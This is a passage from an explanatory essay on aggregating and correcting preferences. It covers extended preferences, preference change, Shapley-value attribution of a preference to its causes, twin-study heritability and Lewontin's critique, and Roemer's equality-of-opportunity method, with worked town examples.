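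We could avoid the circle by requiring everyone to accept each person's ranking of options for their own life. The painter would then have to agree that long hours are better for the surgeon. But the painter isn't mistaken about surgery or the surgeon's wishes, so it is unclear why rationality should require this.

Greaves and Lederman conclude that any theory based on extended preferences has to accept one of three unattractive results. It can fail to respect people's preferences about their own lives, leave very many comparisons between people unsettled, or make the connection between what people prefer and what is better for them depend on the whole pattern of preferences in a way that seems to have no foundation.

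In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues more generally that people's preferences can't be the only source of information about their well-being, though many economists believe they are. If they were, he argues, we couldn't compare different people's well-being at all, and we can. So an aggregation rule has to get its common scale from somewhere else, such as Kolm's comparisons of happiness or a convention like range normalisation.

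### The same person at different times

Someone's extended preferences can also change during their life. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes a struggling artist who might become a successful banker. The two versions of the man rate these positions as follows, on a scale from 0 (the worst position) to 1 (the best). The bottom-left rating is added here to complete the example.

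| Who is judging? | Struggling artist who loves art | Successful banker who loves banking |
|---|---|---|
| The artist | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The banker he might become | 0.2 | 1 |

If we judge each position by the preferences the artist would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. But he doesn't want to become a person who loves banking, and this method gives no weight to his wish to stay as he is. If we always use the preferences he has as an artist, the change lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3, and we have to say he is badly off even though he is content as a banker.

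Averaging a person's preferences over time doesn't help much. Suppose a man was an artist for thirty years and has now been a banker for ten. If we weight his preferences by how long he held them, evening classes in art appreciation might count as good for him even though he now sees no value in them.

Voorhoeve sets aside changes that result from coercion, oppression, unduly limited circumstances or damage to someone's ability to think. In those cases, he says, we may have reason to go by the earlier preferences. So even someone who used extended preferences would have to examine how a preference had changed before deciding which version of the person to consult. Tess's case would be harder still, because the edit happened before she had any preferences, so there is no earlier version of her to consult.

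Because of these difficulties, Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of things that people with different values can recognise as important, such as health, leisure, time with family and success in one's main projects. He would also include the conditions that enable people to keep or develop the tastes they want to have. By that standard, an affordable studio would be good for the artist, even if he would be more satisfied as a banker.

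## Dividing a preference among its causes

Once a town decides which causes to correct for, it still has to work out how much of a preference each cause produced. This question may have no single answer, even if everyone knows all the facts.

Suppose Yara wants her town to build a concert hall rather than a car park. She has a gene that gives her a good ear, and her parents gave her piano lessons. This table shows how strongly she would have preferred the hall with or without each of these influences, on a scale she shares with her neighbours.

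| | No lessons | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gene | 0 | 3 |
| With the gene | 2 | 10 |

If we start with the gene and then add the lessons, her preference rises from 2 to 10, so the lessons add 8. If we add the lessons first, they add only 3. Similarly, the gene adds 2 if it comes first and 7 if it comes last. If we credit each cause with what it adds when it comes last, the shares total 15. If we credit each with what it adds when it comes first, they total 5, so neither method divides up the 10. The totals don't match because the gene and the lessons interact, since people with a good ear get more out of piano lessons.

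In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. We list every order in which the members could have joined, note how much each one adds on joining, and average over all the orders. Here there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of the lessons is

½ × 3 + ½ × 8 = 5.5,

and the gene gets the other 4.5. The shares always add up to the total.

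Now suppose that the town wants to subtract the part of Yara's preference due to her upbringing, and that her neighbour Zach prefers the car park by 4.

| How the rule measures the lessons' share | Share | What is left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they add last | 8 | 2 | Car park |
| What they add first | 3 | 7 | Concert hall |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 4.5 | Concert hall |
| Shapley value, counting piano and teacher separately | 6.33 | 3.67 | Car park |

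The last row assumes that neither the piano nor the teacher would have affected Yara without the other. If we count the piano and the teacher as two causes, there are six possible orders instead of two, and the gene's share falls from 4.5 to 3.67. Zach then gets his car park, even though nothing about Yara has changed.

Shapley showed that his method is the only one that meets a few conditions, including that members who contribute equally get equal shares. That is a good reason to use it when people have to split their winnings. But a gene and a piano can't be treated unfairly, so we have no similar reason to split the effect of their interaction evenly.

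The 2 in the first row is Yara's counterfactual preference, the one she would have had without the lessons. She wouldn't have preferred the hall by 7 or 4.5 in any of the four cases. A rule that uses counterfactual preferences therefore doesn't need to calculate shares. If the town objects to both causes, it should imagine removing them together, which leaves 0. Subtracting 8 for the lessons and 7 for the gene would leave −5, which would wrongly imply that Yara would have preferred a car park without them.

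### When either cause would have been enough

Counterfactual preferences can mislead when more than one cause would have been enough to produce a preference. Suppose two companies ran campaigns for the stadium, and either campaign alone would have won Cal over. Without either one, he would still want the stadium because of the other. If the town considers the campaigns one at a time, it will conclude that neither made a difference and count his preference in full. A sponsor could then protect its campaign by paying for another one.

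The town can prevent this by removing both campaigns at once, which gives Cal back his preference for the park. The Shapley value is still useful if the town wants to charge the companies for the extra cost of the stadium. Each company would then pay half, whereas if each were charged for the difference it made, neither would pay anything.

The case is harder if the backup cause is innocent. Suppose there was only one campaign, and a month after it won Cal over, his daughter joined a football team, which would have made him want a stadium for her sake anyway. The proposal to cancel strategic decisions would count his preference in full, because the sponsor gained nothing by campaigning. But a test like Mele's, which depends on how someone actually acquired a value, might still disqualify the preference. The two kinds of historical rule usually agree, but here a town has to decide whether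 to judge Cal's preference by how he acquired it or by whether the campaign made a difference to it.

### What twin studies measure

Twin studies estimate a preference's heritability, the share of the variation in that preference across a population that is due to genetic differences between people. They report it as the percentage of the preference that genes account for, which seems to be the figure the town was looking for.

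Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023) explain the usual method of estimating a preference's heritability, the share of its variation due to genetic differences, in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. Heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. For example, if the correlation in willingness to gamble is 0.3 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins, the heritability is 20%.

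*Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues, 2009) found a similar figure for both preferences. Other estimates vary widely. *Heritability of attitude toward economic risk* put the figure for risk at 57%. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* reports that another study by Cesarini, which used a game that measures trust, estimated 10% for American twins and 20% for Swedish twins, with a confidence interval of 3% to 38% for the Swedish figure.

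Kettlewell and colleagues averaged the results of earlier studies in which people made choices, and found that genes explained 25% of the variation in attitudes to risk and 38% of the variation in patience. They then had 560 pairs of Australian twins make choices for real money. In their most general models, genes explained 36% to 48% of the variation in aversion to risk, but none of the variation in patience once the analysis allowed for attitudes to risk. In some other models, genes had almost no influence on anything. Part of the difficulty is that people answer such questions inconsistently, and the standard method counts this noise as an effect of each twin's separate experiences. In *Genetic Architecture of Economic Preferences*, Cesarini (2012) reports that the correlation between identical twins on one measure of risk aversion rises to 0.70 after a correction for noise.

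Twins can also influence each other. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied 44,500 pairs of American twins. The part of their pay that depended on which firm they worked for seemed to be 21% heritable. But twins often work at the same firm, and when the researchers left out those pairs, the figure fell to 7%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They also cite an average heritability of 31% across 35 twin studies of social values. If identical twins discuss politics more than fraternal twins do, their conversations may account for some of that 31%.

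### Shares of variation and shares of a preference

Even with a perfect estimate of heritability, the town couldn't work out how much of Yara's preference came from her genes, as the geneticist Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006; first published in 1974). If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amount of mortar with the number of bricks won't show who did more. It makes just as little sense to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes.

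Researchers therefore ask instead how much of the variation between people goes with variation in each cause. The answer depends on who else is in the population. Suppose that half the people in each of three towns have Yara's gene, and that the gene doesn't affect who gets lessons. Everyone's preference for a concert hall follows the table at the start of this section.

| Who gets piano lessons? | Variation due to the gene | Due to lessons | Due to their interaction |
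|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| 90% of people | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Yara could live in any of these towns. In the third, lessons explain none of the variation, but without them her preference for the hall would be 2 instead of 10.

Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation doesn't always reduce the total variation. If everyone in the first town got lessons, and so had the same upbringing, the variance of their preferences would rise from 4.8 to 12.3, because lessons have much more effect on people who have the gene.

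High heritability doesn't show that a trait is hard to change. Cesarini recalls that the psychologist Hans Eysenck thought findings about heritability meant that a British commission on the distribution of income "might as well pack up." The economist Arthur Goldberger replied that, by the same reasoning, if poor eyesight was largely genetic, a commission on the distribution of eyeglasses could pack up too.

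Heritability also does not show that society had nothing to do with a trait. In one of Lewontin's examples, genes affect skin colour and employers discriminate by skin colour, so economic success counts as heritable. If people who face such discrimination learn to want less, their modest wants will look genetic as well. A rule that corrected for upbringing but accepted whatever came from genes would leave the effects of discrimination uncorrected.

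Lewontin's argument has one exception, which is when the effects of the causes simply add up. If the lessons had added 3 whether or not Yara had the gene, she would have preferred the hall by 5, and every method of counting would give the lessons a share of 3. Lewontin thinks researchers often assume for convenience that causes add up like this, and that experiments on plants and fruit flies show many cases in which they don't.

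### What would replace an upbringing?

We can imagine Yara without piano lessons, but not without any upbringing, because a baby nobody raised wouldn't survive long enough to form preferences about concert halls. Asking what Yara would want without her upbringing therefore means asking what she would want with a different one. If her parents had sent her to football practice, she might prefer the hall by 1, and if they had sent her to a choir school, by 9. So her actual upbringing added 9 compared with football practice, or 1 compared with choir school.

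Researchers can choose a baseline to suit their question, such as the old textbooks in the Chinese study or a random feed for a recommender system. But a town that wants to correct people's preferences has to defend its baseline. It could use whatever Yara's parents would otherwise have done, but if that was singing lessons, they would have influenced her just as strongly. It could use the average upbringing in the town, but where Jayamma lived, that may have taught girls to expect lower wages than their brothers. Or the town could use a good upbringing, but many people would disagree about what counts as good, for the same reasons they disagree about concert halls.

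The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a similar problem for egalitarians who want to remove the effects of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* illustrates it with two people stranded on different islands. By luck, one island is fertile and the other barren. If somebody delivers a shipload of fertiliser to the barren island, the two may become equally well off. But neither controlled the delivery, so their equality is as much a matter of luck as their inequality was.

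In a pair of papers by Hurley and Arneson, Hurley argues that luck may help determine what a society should redistribute, but not how to redistribute it. If bad luck means having less than other people through no fault of one's own, removing it leads to equality, but only because the definition already compares people. If it means having less than one might have had, there is no reason to expect removing it to make people equal. *Just deserts come with a topping of luck*, a Times Higher Education review of Hurley's book on the subject, adds that there may be no definite answer to what someone would have had without luck.

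Cohen and Arneson reply that they start from equality, rather than deriving it from the absence of luck, and use luck to decide which departures from it are acceptable. This is a reasonable answer about money, because equal shares are an obvious place to start. Giving everyone's preferences equal weight is just as obvious, but it doesn't help the town decide what Yara's preference should be. If the town replaces her love of music with the preference an average upbringing would have given her, she will have had no more control over the new preference than over the old one. Treating her as indifferent favours Zach, who then gets his car park.

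Sometimes removing a cause would remove the person as well. Suppose Yara's parents met in a choir. If they had never cared about music, she wouldn't have had piano lessons, but she also wouldn't have existed. We could instead imagine that they lost interest in music the day after she was born, and guess what she would have preferred then. But this changes the question, and somebody has to decide that the parents' love of music counts as a cause only after that day.

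### Roemer's method

Roemer, who imagined dividing his estate among three children, has a method that avoids asking what anyone would be like without their circumstances. As Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, explain, it grew out of the objection that equalising welfare fails to hold people responsible for their choices. Roemer (2023), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, describes his method as an algorithm, which goes roughly like this:

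1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as income or life expectancy, and list the policies that could affect it.
2. List the circumstances for which people aren't responsible, such as their parents' education.
3. Sort people into types, so that everyone in a type has about the same circumstances.
4. Rank the people within each type by how much effort they made. Assume that people at the same rank in different types tried equally hard.
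5. Treat differences between people at the same rank in different types as unchosen, and look for a policy that reduces them. Hold people responsible for differences within a type.

The fourth step compares people by their rank within their type, because people in some types typically make less effort than people in others, and no individual controls what is typical. The following example uses invented figures for years of schooling, and Roemer's method treats staying at school as a kind of effort.

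| Rank within type | Labourers' children | Teachers' children |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of 20% | 6 | 10 |
| Ahead of 50% | 8 | 13 |
| Ahead of 80% | 11 | 16 |

Pia, a labourer's daughter, stayed at school for 11 years, longer than 80% of labourers' children. A teacher's son stayed for 13 years, longer than only 50% of teachers' children, so by this measure Pia tried harder. A teacher's child at her rank stayed for 16 years, and she did not choose that five-year gap. She can take credit for the three years she stayed beyond the typical labourer's child, who left after eight.

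A rule for combining preferences could match people by their rank within their own group. Suppose the typical widow in the village prefers the clinic to the road by 2 and the typical married woman by 5. Suppose also that a widow whose preference is stronger than those of 80% of widows prefers the clinic by 3, and a married woman at the same rank prefers it by 7. The village could then count a widow's 2 as a 5 and a widow's 3 as a 7. These adjusted figures come from real women in better circumstances, but using them assumes that the two groups would want the clinic equally if their circumstances were the same. Widows may be older and need doctors more, in which case 7 is too low. The same method could also lower the married women's figures to match the widows', so the village has to decide which group's figures to adjust.

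Not everyone would accept this kind of correction. *Inequality of Opportunity*, a set of slides by Roemer and Trannoy, attributes to Dworkin and Fleurbaey the view that people are responsible for their preferences, and to Cohen and Roemer the view that people are responsible for what they control. On the first view, the widows' circumstances may entitle them to more money or better treatment, but don't give the village a reason to correct their preferences.

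Comparing ranks also doesn't solve every problem about effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Adam and Beatrice, who would each work hard if they were talented but not otherwise. Beatrice is talented and Adam isn't. Claude, who has little talent, would work hard in any case, and Dorothy, who has plenty, never would. If we reward people for their actual effort, Adam gets less than Beatrice only because he is untalented. If we reward them for the average of what they would do with and without talent, Beatrice gets less than Claude for working just as hard. If we use Roemer's method with talent as the only circumstance, we compare Adam with Claude and conclude that Adam didn't try. To help Adam, we would have to count being easily discouraged as a circumstance too.

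### Who decides what counts as a circumstance?

The main objection to Roemer's method is that choosing this list is a moral judgment, and the result depends almost entirely on it. Suppose Pia lived next door to a school. If we add distance from school to the list, we compare her only with labourers' children who also lived near one, and 11 years of schooling may be typical for them. She then gets credit for average effort instead of for being ahead of 80% of all labourers' children.

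If we keep adding circumstances, each type will eventually contain only one person. Nobody will then be ahead of anyone else of their type, so every difference will count as unchosen. If we list no circumstances, everyone belongs to the same type and is responsible for everything. We can't use the method to decide where to stop between these extremes, just as we couldn't use the regress to decide how far back to look.

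Roemer accepts this. His method requires the researcher to say which circumstances are important, and in his earlier work he proposed that each society should decide what goes on the list through its own political process. People with different views about responsibility can then use the same method and see what follows from each view. This is a good reply when the question is how much to spend on schools, because the list is public and anyone who thinks it leaves out something important can say so.

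Letting the town choose the list of circumstances is less satisfactory when the town wants to correct the preferences it uses to make decisions, because it would choose the list using those same preferences. If widows have learned to see the way everyone treats them as normal, they may not ask the town to list widowhood. The town could choose the list using corrected preferences, but it would first need a list to correct them.

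### Money that people saved, inherited, won or stole

The dispute about wealth in the *CEV-inspired models* thread shows how people can mistake a necessary cause for the whole explanation. One participant asked whether savers should get some return for letting others invest their capital. Somebody objected that people can also inherit, win or steal their money, and the reply was that people who can't delay gratification will soon spend it. A commenter offered Jefri Bolkiah, a prince of Brunei famous for his extravagance, as a counterexample.

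Suppose Ravi inherited £200,000, left it invested for twenty years, and now has £600,000. He would have nothing if he had been impatient and spent the money, or if he had inherited nothing. If we add the two causes one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds £600,000, whichever order we choose. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it credits his patience and his inheritance with £300,000 each. The participant who stressed patience was right that Ravi wouldn't be rich without it, but he wouldn't be rich without his parents' money either. The need for patience therefore doesn't show that he earned the whole £600,000, or any particular part of it.

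If Ravi had stolen the £200,000, his patience would have been just as necessary, but few people would let him keep half. They would want him to return what he stole, though they might disagree about who owns the £400,000 it has earned since. The theft cancels his claim to the money, however well he looked after it, rather than just reducing the share of his wealth he can take credit for.

If Ravi had won the money in a lottery, he would have chosen to buy the ticket, but winning would have been luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dworkin would let the result stand, because people who avoided the gamble also gave up the chance of winning. "All-luck" egalitarians think it is just as unfair for Ravi to be better off because of a winning ticket as because of rich parents.

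Roemer's method could rank each saver among people in similar circumstances. A cleaner who saves 5% of her wages when most cleaners save nothing would rank above an heir who saves 30% when most heirs save 40%. Someone in the thread similarly concluded that a rule meant to reward delayed gratification should, on average, reward poorer people more. But the AI would also need to decide whether to count a thrifty upbringing, or even a thrifty temperament, as a circumstance.

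Wealth is easier to deal with, because an aggregation rule can ignore bargaining power. Range normalisation does this by scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, regardless of what they own. A rule can't ignore people's preferences in the same way, because those are what it has to combine, and any preferences it substituted would have causes too.
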